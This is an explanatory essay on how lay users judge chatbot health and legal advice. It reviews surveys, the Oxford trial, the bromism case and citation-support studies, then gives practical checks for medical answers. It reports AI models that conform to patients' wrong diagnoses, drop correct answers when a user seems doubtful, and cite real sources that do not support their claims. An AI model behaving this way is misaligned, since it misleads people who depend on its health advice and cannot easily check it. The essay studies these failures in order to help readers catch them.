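Lay users are poor at telling a chatbot's sound suggestions from its false ones, and a professional has a chance to correct an answer only if the user decides to ask one.

### How many people ask, and how many then see a doctor?

Between a quarter and a third of American adults ask chatbots about their health. According to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a quarter use them to diagnose symptoms, and nearly everyone who uses them for health finds the answers at least somewhat helpful. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in early 2026 that 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health in the past year. Its May poll (KFF, 2026) found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

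Many of these people never consult a professional. In the earlier KFF poll, 58% of those who had asked about physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about mental health. Since 29% of adults had asked about physical health, about 12% of adults asked a chatbot about it and did not follow up with a provider. Among adults under 30, the figure was 21%.

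Not seeing a doctor is often sensible, for example when someone has a mild cold. The more worrying figure is the 41% of users who said a major reason for asking was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. For them, the chatbot's answer helps determine whether they see a professional at all. A user wrongly told that a symptom suggests cancer will probably see a doctor, who can correct the error, but one wrongly told that a symptom is harmless may stay at home, leaving the error uncorrected.

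Gallup and West Health surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, as Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14% said its advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in that time. The report puts this at 14 million adults, which seems too high. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) puts the number who have ever used AI for health at 66 million, and 14% of even that larger group is only about nine million.

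Surveys differ on how much users trust the answers. In the Gallup survey, 33% of recent users trusted the information and only 4% trusted it strongly, but in the KFF poll, 69% of those who had asked about physical health trusted AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, because a third of Gallup's respondents said they neither trusted nor distrusted the information. In the second KFF poll, 56% of adults, and 69% of monthly users, were confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false. A poll can't show whether that confidence is justified, so researchers have to give people answers and see what they do with them.

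### An experiment with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as a student whose severe headache began suddenly on a night out. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose the service they needed on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced that choice.

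The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, and most chose a search engine or a website they trusted, often the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 responses. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each scenario, and a response counted as correct if it named at least one of those conditions.

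The researchers also tested each model alone on the full text of the scenarios. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right service in 56.3%. But participants in every chatbot group named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so at most just under half of the control group named one. They were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that doctors would want to rule out. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a service, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

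Rebecca Payne, the general practitioner who led the medical side of the study, warns in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. The trial supports this in that most chatbot users chose the wrong service, and going to the right place matters more for a patient than naming the condition. But most people without a chatbot also chose the wrong service. The results give little reason to prefer a chatbot to the NHS website, though they don't show that using one leads people to seek the wrong care more often.

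### Failing to tell and failing to judge

A user can leave out information the model needs or misjudge its answer. Bean and colleagues searched each conversation for the conditions the model had mentioned, which gives a rough idea of how much each failure contributed.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
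| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. More than half of the loss therefore came after the model had named a relevant condition.

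Missing information explains much of the first drop. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant, given a description of gallstone symptoms, never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The participants had the full description in front of them, whereas a real patient also has to work out which sensations are worth mentioning. Doctors ask questions to get missing details, so the failure is partly the model's.

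The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the user gave more details. Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line.

In the most alarming example, two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, though only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such a bleed. But both had mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which should have been enough to prompt a warning. A lay user who received the first answer could not have known that one more word might have changed it.

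The second drop is about judgement, because participants did little to filter out the models' wrong suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%. The difference is too large to be chance, but very small for a step that is supposed to remove errors.

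These percentages may slightly understate how well both the models and the participants did. A condition counted as wrong if none of the four doctors had listed it, even if it was reasonable to consider. The researchers had also asked for all the conditions participants considered relevant, so a careful person might have kept a doubtful one. But participants listed fewer conditions than the models had suggested, which means they were choosing among the suggestions and doing it badly.

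Some participants justified their choices with reasons unrelated to medicine, such as that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could answer. A few did much better. One participant noticed that Llama 3 had misunderstood the symptoms of a kidney stone, corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Another seems to have deliberately held back some information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. Lay users can therefore sometimes catch errors, though the averages show that most didn't.

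Participants in the GPT-4o group were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although their own answers were no better. Satisfaction figures like those from Pew and KFF are therefore poor evidence that users received sound advice.

The trial is limited because its participants were paid volunteers playing a part, without the pain or fear of a real illness and with nothing to lose from a wrong answer. Real patients might take more care, or might panic. The scenarios also covered common conditions, and Bean and colleagues point out that the results might differ for rare ones.

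The models also date from 2024, and much stronger ones have come out since. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between the model's medical knowledge and what the user takes from it. The 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so more medical knowledge could improve that result only slightly. It could help more with choosing a service, which the models got wrong in over 40% of cases even when given the full scenario. To narrow that gap, a model would have to ask better questions and make its main recommendation hard to miss. Only a test with people can show whether a newer model does this.

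### Inaccurate answers that read well

The Oxford participants had to manage a whole conversation. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed people finished answers instead. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated whether each of the model's answers was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers used these ratings to class 56% of the answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. They then ran three experiments with about 100 people each, using 30 answers from doctors and 30 accurate and 30 inaccurate answers from the model.

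In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a language model had written each answer. They were right about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. Their confidence averaged about 3.9 out of 5 and was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong. They also found the model's answers easier to understand than the doctors', whether or not the answers were accurate.

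The second experiment comes closer to testing whether people can recognise a false statement, which is a different skill from recognising a machine's writing. Participants who didn't know the source rated the model's inaccurate answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate answers, including advice that could have done harm or sent them to a doctor needlessly.

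One of the HealthTap questions shows why this is difficult. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. The model replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The model's answer sounds careful and balanced to a reader who doesn't know the cause, and it takes medical knowledge to see that it misses the point of the question.

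The paper's title overstates the evidence. An answer counted as "low accuracy" even if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so participants may have been right to find some of those answers acceptable. The doctors' answers were a weak comparison because they were quick forum replies, some with spelling mistakes. Participants rated the accurate model answers above the doctors' and the inaccurate ones about level with them, so they may have noticed some difference in quality. The answers were only about 40 words long, and people might judge the longer answers of current chatbots differently.

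Still, the result fits the Oxford trial. In both studies, people lacked the knowledge to test the answers they judged, and clear writing did not help them tell good advice from bad.

### When the patient already has a theory

Many people come to a chatbot with a diagnosis in mind, and the way they describe their symptoms can steer the model towards it. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) measured this effect in a simulation. GPT-4o-Mini played the patient in 1,273 multiple-choice cases written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, emphasised whatever supported it and played down the rest, but left nothing out. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose a diagnosis.

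| Model | Correct with a neutral patient | Correct with a patient set on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

Each case had four options, so ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with a biased patient. The two strongest models lost only seven to nine points, which suggests that newer models may lose even less.

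Zuo and colleagues also report that, for every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's preferred answer, and they take this as a sign of systematic conformity. But each case had three wrong options, so a third of the errors would match by chance. The preferred answer was also the most plausible of the three, which would raise that share even for a model that ignored the patient's preference. The fall in accuracy is much better evidence of conformity, because the facts of the case were the same in both versions.

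Warnings in the prompt about possible bias helped little and inconsistently. Having a second model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and make the diagnosis worked better, raising accuracy by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to separating the conversation from the diagnosis. But o1-mini also reasons better than most of the models it replaced, and the weakest ones gained the most, so part of the improvement may come from using a better model.

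A patient who holds a theory this firmly through three rounds is an extreme case, and the simulated patients' theories were always wrong. Real patients are often right, and when they are, a model that leans towards their view is more likely to be right too. Simulated patients in general may also be poor substitutes for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with a language model, the simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones did, and their results for individual scenarios did not predict the real participants' results.

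The main danger of steering is that agreement feels like confirmation. Suppose a patient's theory has a 50% chance of being right, and the chatbot agrees with 90% of right theories and 10% of wrong ones. If it agrees, the theory is now 90% likely to be right. If the chatbot still agrees with 90% of right theories but also with 60% of wrong ones, its agreement raises the probability only to 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). The two chatbots' replies could be identical, so the patient can't tell which kind she is using. The *BMJ Open* audit found problems in about half of the answers to leading questions, which suggests that steering can also happen outside a simulation.

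### A man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who spent three weeks in hospital after arriving convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and make people see and hear things that are not there.

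The doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know what he asked ChatGPT or what answer he got. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5, an old version, what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. The man may have received a true statement about chemistry and applied it to food. In that case, ChatGPT's error was failing to ask what the bromide was for and to warn him against eating it, and a chemistry book would have confirmed the statement. ChatGPT may instead have recommended bromide as a seasoning, which would be a dangerous hallucination. The case shows that a person can come to serious harm after consulting a chatbot, but not how often this happens or which kind of failure was responsible.

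ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. The ranking reflects its specialists' judgement about which dangers need attention, not a count of injuries. Nobody seems to have a good count. A patient who stayed at home because of a chatbot's answer may never tell a doctor, and the doctor may not think to ask.

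### Legal advice that nobody checks

People who ask chatbots about legal problems are in a similar position, although there is less evidence on how they judge the answers. *Credible, Not Always Correct* analyses 153 accounts posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026 by people who had used a language model for their own legal matter. Only 17.3% described checking the output independently, by comparing models, looking at an authoritative source or asking a professional. In 30 accounts (19.6%), the writer asked other Reddit users for their opinion before acting. More than 60% of the accounts mention neither step.

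People don't write down everything they do, so the true share who checked must be higher. Reddit users who post about AI may also differ from other people with legal problems. Some of the checks were also weak. Fifteen users put the same question to several models, and one described making them "argue with each other". Comparing models can expose a mistake that only one of them makes, but not one that they share.

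People who ask strangers in forums get the most replies where readers are least likely to discuss the law. In legal forums, 65.9% of replies discussed the substance of the matter, but a post received only 2.5 replies on average. Posts in AI forums averaged 38.4 replies, of which 11.3% discussed the substance.

In law too, a good result is weak evidence that the advice was right. Several writers reported that a letter in a lawyer's style made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time, and one landlord waived a fee within minutes. The letter may have stated the law correctly, or the landlord may have given in to its tone. Among the accounts with a clear outcome, good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1, but people are more likely to post about their successes, and nobody verified the outcomes.

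The other side's lawyer may be the first person to test the advice. Half of the writers whose opponent was another individual without a lawyer reported a favourable outcome, compared with 25.8% of those whose opponent had a lawyer. This may be partly because lawyers catch errors, but an opponent with a lawyer is also harder to beat. One writer nearly failed to serve court papers on a defendant because the model had invented the court's address. Checking the court's website would have revealed the error in a minute, but even an easy check helps only if the user thinks to make it.

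### When there is no doctor or lawyer to ask

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that an imperfect answer may be better than none. In the early 2026 KFF poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% gave cost as a major reason. In the Gallup survey, 21% of recent users had turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them.

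Users also report benefits. Raynes and Maese found that 46% of those who had used AI for health felt more confident when talking to a provider, and 22% said it helped them identify a problem earlier. These are self-reports, but a patient who understands her test results and asks better questions has benefited, even if she can't check everything the AI tells her.

The case is at least as strong in law. *Credible, Not Always Correct* cites the Legal Services Corporation's estimate that low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems. A tenant who would otherwise not answer an eviction notice could be much better off sending a flawed letter.

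This argument resembles the case for harm reduction in clinics, but here no professional reviews the output, so the tool has to be good enough on its own. The people who rely on it most may also be the least sceptical. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. If a chatbot wrongly tells them that a symptom can wait, they are less likely to have an upcoming appointment where someone would notice the mistake.

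For someone with a phone, the alternative to a chatbot is also rarely "none". The control group in the Oxford trial had no doctor either, and with search engines and the NHS website they named conditions better than the chatbot users and chose services about as well. That result counts against the argument in Britain, where patients have a good public website in their own language. It is weaker evidence about places with no such source, or about people who find a long web page harder to read than a conversation. Comparing search with chatbots is also becoming harder, because many search engines now put an AI summary above their results.

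In a fair test, researchers would recruit people with real symptoms and poor access to care, and randomly assign them to use either a current chatbot or ordinary web pages without AI summaries. They would follow participants for several weeks and record how many went to the right service, how many serious conditions went untreated for too long, and how many visits were unnecessary. The trial would need to be large because serious conditions are rare. If 2% of people in the web-page group had a harmful delay and the chatbot reduced that to 1.5%, the trial would need about 11,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

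Smaller studies could test lay users' judgement directly. Researchers could plant errors in some of a chatbot's answers, as the team in Lahore did with doctors, and count how many errors people notice when they are free to look things up. With permission, they could also compare patients' saved conversations with their later medical records. That would show what the chatbot told people who then stayed at home, information that the doctors in the bromide case lacked.

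## How can a reader judge whether medical information is authentic?

People who judge a chatbot's medical answer by how it reads often get it wrong, so a useful check has to bring in something from outside the conversation. A reader can ask four questions about any medical claim:

1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Does it support the claim?
3. Is it current and reliable?
4. Does it apply to the person asking?

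Peng and Feng (2026) draw similar distinctions in *When fluency outpaces provenance*. They point out that a list of citations often shows only whether the sources exist, and not always reliably.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes software that checks medical answers one claim at a time. Few people have time to do this by hand for every sentence of a long answer, but a reader can check the one or two claims that would change what she does.

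### A painkiller and a blood-pressure tablet

Suppose a 68-year-old woman takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and wants something for a sore knee. A chatbot tells her she can safely take ibuprofen for a week and cites a journal article.

A reader can start by looking for the article in PubMed, the free database of medical research run by the US National Library of Medicine. She can search by title, DOI (a permanent code that publishers give to each article) or PubMed number. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) notes that each PubMed number belongs to exactly one paper and that software can look it up in under ten seconds. Checking a reference with only an author and a year takes a person about two to five minutes, including checking that the paper supports the claim. She should also compare the title in PubMed with the one in the reference, because an invented number can belong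 to an unrelated paper.

A source that doesn't appear in PubMed may still be real, because PubMed doesn't cover every journal, guideline or website. A reader should also search for the exact title in an ordinary search engine. A reference to a real paper may also contain mistakes. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers had GPT and Gemini draft updates to a lymphoma guideline. GPT invented 12 studies and consistently swapped papers' first and last authors.

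Sometimes a chatbot's answer gives the reader no source to look up. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* reports that four chatbots, when asked for credible sources, mostly named organizations without linking to a page. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* found that models often give no references unless the user requests them. The reader should therefore ask for a title and a link, and treat the claim as unsourced if the chatbot provides neither.

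If the article exists, she should read its abstract to see what the researchers measured and in whom. Suppose it reports a small trial in which ibuprofen barely raised blood pressure in middle-aged people with healthy kidneys. That is relevant, but it doesn't show that the combination is safe for her. Pan and colleagues give a more blatant example of a mismatch, a model's answer that cites a trial as evidence of a treatment's large benefit when the trial found none.

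She can then check the date and whether PubMed shows a retraction notice, which means the journal has withdrawn the article. The type of evidence matters too, because one small trial carries less weight than a guideline that considers all the trials. In the lymphoma drafts, Gemini often presented early trial results as established treatment, so she shouldn't rely on a chatbot's description of how strong the evidence is.

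It is most useful to compare the chatbot's answer with a source she finds without its help, such as a national health service's website, a clinical guideline or the drug's label. Here the quickest source is the label on the box. The US label for over-the-counter ibuprofen advises people with high blood pressure or kidney disease, and people taking a diuretic (a drug that makes the body pass more water), to ask a doctor before using it. This contradicts the chatbot's simple assurance.

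The hardest question is whether the claim applies to her. According to the lisinopril label, taking it with drugs like ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, especially in people who are older, dehydrated or taking a diuretic, or who already have weak kidneys. She is 68, she may not know how well her kidneys work, and some lisinopril tablets also contain a diuretic, so she has to ask a pharmacist or doctor. Moëll and Sand Aronsson give even physicians similar advice. A model may correctly report that two common drugs have no major interaction in general, but miss a rare one or fail to account for the patient's kidneys or liver, so the physician still needs to check an interaction database or ask a pharmacist.

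A lay user should stop checking and ask a pharmacist whenever the answer depends on something she can't measure or interpret, or when two good sources disagree. She can show the pharmacist both sources rather than settle the disagreement herself. She should also ask before she stops taking a prescribed medicine to make room for a new one.

### How often do cited sources support the answer?

The best-known test of medical citations is SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues developed at Stanford University. *Generating Medical Errors* (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes the first version. The software writes questions based on pages written for patients, a reference work for doctors and a Reddit forum, then collects each language model's answers and the sources it cites. It splits each answer into statements and has GPT-4 check whether any of the cited sources supports each one.

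The team tested five models on 1,200 questions. Even for the best, GPT-4 with retrieval, up to 30% of statements were not supported by any source it cited, and nearly half of its answers had at least one such statement. The published version covers seven models. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), 50% to 90% of their answers were not fully supported, and about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported even with web search.

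These figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in the same answers. If each answer had five statements and 30% of all statements lacked support, spread at random, only about 17% of answers (0.7⁵) would be fully supported. More than half of the answers from GPT-4 with retrieval were fully supported. A reader who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

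Answers were less well supported for questions that resemble what patients ask. Only 30% of the answers that GPT-4 with retrieval gave to questions from Reddit were fully supported. These questions often had no clear answer or needed information from several areas of medicine.

A statement can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it. In one of the team's examples, the model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and need less energy. But resuscitation guidelines have long recommended 360 joules for monophasic machines, so the model was right even though its source didn't support the dose. SourceCheckup would count this as a failure, and a reader who checked the citation would learn only that she needs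 another source. In another example, the source contradicted the model. GPT-4 claimed that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but according to its source, the evidence did not support this.

Those models are now old, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 newer ones a more demanding task. The models had to answer 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and attach an exact quotation to each claim. Most were good at supplying exact quotations. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

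Opus 5's quotations nearly always supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the guideline sections that the model had read, they found full support for many more of its claims, bringing the total to 85.1%. Most of the failures therefore came from quoting too little. For example, a quotation might confirm that doctors recommend a drug but not the dose that the model gave in the same sentence. A reader can often find the missing evidence by reading the paragraphs around the quotation in the guideline.

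The conditions were favourable, because the questions came from the guidelines and the model had the relevant sections available. A language model also judged whether each quotation was sufficient. In ordinary use, a chatbot may have to find its own sources, which may be poor. The chatbots in the *BMJ Open* audit gave accurate and complete details for only about 40% of their references, according to the Miami Herald.

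### Why a real citation can make a false claim more convincing

A reader who sees a link may assume that someone has already checked the claim. Peng and Feng suggest that a citation can lead readers to stop looking, especially when opening the source takes effort. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch physicians said that checking references reassured them. That reassurance makes sense only if they read the cited passage rather than just recognize the journal's name.

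Models can also add citations to sentences that don't come from the cited source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who examined the internal workings of a model with retrieval. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A model can therefore write a sentence from memory and cite a real paper on the same subject.

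Citing a real paper makes a false sentence more credible because readers trust the journal. That may be why physicians in the dermatology experiment with CORA so often gave up correct answers. Lay users are probably easier to mislead this way because they know less about what the source should contain. A link is useful if the reader opens it and looks for the exact claim, but otherwise it may do more harm than good.

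### Leaving the page

Lateral reading means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about it and its claims. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts it with checklists such as CRAAP, which covers a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. A reader can answer many of the checklist's questions without leaving the page. But a clinic selling an unproven treatment can publish a recent, professional-looking page full of references, while it has much less control over what others write about it.

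When a chatbot cites a source, the reader can apply the method to that source. She can search for the name of the organization behind it to see who runs the organization, who pays for it and whether independent medical bodies agree with it. SIFT, a common way of teaching the method, has four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its original context.

People who know the method may still use it badly. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked 261 adults to search the web for the answer to one health question each, such as whether traction (stretching the spine) helps lower back pain. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group saw ordinary search results. The second also saw a summary from an AI model that the researchers had told to give the wrong answer. The third saw the same summary and could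 also talk to a chatbot that taught lateral reading but refused to answer the health question.

Many people engaged seriously with the teaching chatbot, but it did not significantly improve their answers or make them search more. Bink and colleagues think one reason is that chatting left less time for reading other pages. They expected the whole study to take about seven minutes, so the result is better evidence against teaching the method during a search than against the method itself. People who already knew the method might have done better.

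Searching without a plan can also make things worse. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online to check news stories made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading story as true. People with weak digital skills were especially likely to find unreliable results. In a medical experiment it also cites, web search made people less likely to agree blindly with a chatbot and improved their accuracy, but people with the chatbot still did worse overall than people without one.

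These results suggest that it is better to choose a source before searching. Someone checking a medicine should go straight to the label or a national health service's page, because the top search result may be an advertisement, a forum or another AI summary.

### Asking the same question again

Models generate text partly at random, and *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* notes that an identical prompt need not produce an identical answer. Asking a question more than once can therefore expose a guess, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday. If a chatbot recommends 200 milligrams in one conversation and 400 in another, the reader knows that at least one answer is wrong or depends on something she hasn't mentioned. Small differences in wording mean little.

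Agreement between the answers is much weaker evidence, because a model that has learned a mistake will keep repeating it. Ogundoyin and colleagues asked each of 1,500 custom medical chatbots and ten open-source medical models the same clinical question five times. The open-source models gave more consistent but less accurate answers than the custom chatbots. Consistency can therefore be a property of the model and poor evidence that an answer is true.

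A reader who asks the model a second time should do so in a new conversation, where it can't see its earlier answer, and should word the question neutrally. Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor test because a model may change a correct answer when the user seems to doubt it.

### Asking a second model

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 199 people answered six general-knowledge questions with a chatbot that gave the wrong answer to three. They could also consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. People who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, but people who used web search did not.

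This is weaker evidence for using a second model than it seems, because the researchers had planted the wrong answers. Nothing made another chatbot likely to repeat them, whereas two chatbots that had learned the same medical myth might both give the same wrong answer. People also chose whether to consult another AI tool, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

How much agreement between two models tells a reader depends on how many errors the models share. Suppose each model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on is 94% likely to be right (64 ÷ 68). If half of each model's errors have a cause that makes both models wrong, and the rest are independent, the figure falls to about 86%. If they make all the same errors, it is 80%,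 the same as for one model alone.

Models may share errors because their developers train them on much of the same public text, or because their search tools find the same web pages. If a popular page contains an outdated dose, two chatbots can repeat it in different words and look like two independent sources. Peng and Feng point out that there is little direct evidence of how often this happens with consumer health questions. A reader should check whether the two models rely on different evidence, and count two links to the same study as one source.

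A second model is probably more useful for checking whether a text supports a claim than for deciding whether the claim is true. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models struggled to match professional fact-checkers' ratings, but did better with carefully selected evidence. In the SourceCheckup project, GPT-4 was given both the statement and the source, and agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than individual doctors agreed with each other. So a reader who finds a guideline hard to follow could paste the relevant passage into a second chatbot and ask which parts of the claim the passage supports. She should still read the sentences the chatbot cites.

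### How sure the model sounds

A model's stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A reader can't tell from one conversation whether a model is calibrated. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration among the remaining problems of medical models.

A detailed explanation is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Researchers at Washington State University warn that AI can give persuasive explanations for wrong answers, according to OrthoAtlanta's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims*. A friendly tone may also mislead. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a warm chatbot and others a neutral one, and those with the warm chatbot agreed with it more when it was wrong.

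A model's stated uncertainty is more informative than its stated confidence because it gives the reader something specific to check, such as a dose. It therefore makes sense to ask which part of an answer is least certain, but the other parts still need checking if they matter. Ratings from several other models helped doctors in the traffic-light trial, but those doctors also had the training to reconsider a diagnosis.

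### Is the tool what it claims to be?

Almost anyone can publish a chatbot with a medical name. In January 2026, Ogundoyin and colleagues found 6,233 medical chatbots in OpenAI's store, where users can offer customized versions of ChatGPT. One account had published 690 of them. Ogundoyin and colleagues warn that names such as "Instant Diagnosis AI" can make a tool seem more authoritative than it is. About 91% of the chatbots had no user ratings, and among the most popular ones, good reviews had almost no relation to accuracy. Between 25% and 30% of the chatbots they tested scored poorly for accuracy, although another language model assigned those scores.

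Some of these chatbots also send information to outside services. Ogundoyin and colleagues examined 170 that could do so and found that 57% had no accessible privacy policy. Readers may want to check for a policy before typing in a medical history.

Professional branding doesn't show that a tool's answers are reliable either. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarizes a 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which three general models outperformed two specialized clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, in all three parts of the test. In one part, clinicians rated answers to 100 real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them. But Peng, Li and colleagues compared 18 models and found that specialist medical models did better on diagnosis, while general ones did better on decision support and dialogue. The better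 choice may depend on the task.

The documents a tool searches can matter more than its name. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, GPT-4o answered 60% of questions about neurology guidelines correctly by itself and 87% when it could search guideline documents. A different model with web search answered 67% correctly. The two search systems may have scored differently partly because they used different models, but GPT-4o's improvement came from the documents. The test was also easy for retrieval because the documents contained the answers.

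A reader can ask five things about a medical chatbot:

- Who runs it, and do they name the doctors or institution responsible?
- Has anyone other than the seller published a test of it?
- Did the test involve this kind of question and users like her?
- Which documents does it search, and when did someone last update them?
- If the seller says that a regulator approved it, what use did the regulator approve?

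A good test can also go out of date. Moëll and Sand Aronsson note that chat apps may not show which version a person is using, and that an update can make the answers worse. If a company can't answer these questions, its medical chatbot deserves no more trust than a general one.

### Errors that no source check finds

Checking an answer's sources doesn't show what the answer leaves out. An answer about ibuprofen might correctly give the usual dose and common side effects but omit the warning about kidneys.

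A reader can find some of a chatbot's omissions by reading all of an official page, especially the sections on who should not take a medicine and when to get help. If the page includes a warning the chatbot left out, she can ask a pharmacist whether it matters for her. This works for standard warnings, but not for facts about the patient that are missing from both the page and the chatbot's information.

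In the Oxford study, people often left out symptoms that the models needed. A user can reduce this problem by giving the following facts at the start:

- age, sex, and whether she is or could be pregnant
- what is wrong, when it began, whether it came on suddenly, how bad it is and whether it is getting worse
- every medicine she takes, with doses, including ones bought without a prescription, herbal products and supplements
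- allergies, long-term conditions, and any kidney or liver disease
- recent operations, injuries, test results and changes of medicine

She can then tell the model to ask for any other details it needs before answering, and to list the warning signs that would mean she needs care today. Her question should be open, such as "What could be causing this?" rather than "Is this stress?", so that the model can consider other causes. She should leave out her name, address and record numbers.

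These instructions are based on ways that conversations have gone wrong, but the Oxford study did not test whether they help. The instructions can't supply facts that the user doesn't know, such as her kidney function, or replace an examination. A person in pain may also describe her symptoms badly even if she follows the instructions carefully.

### How much checking is enough?

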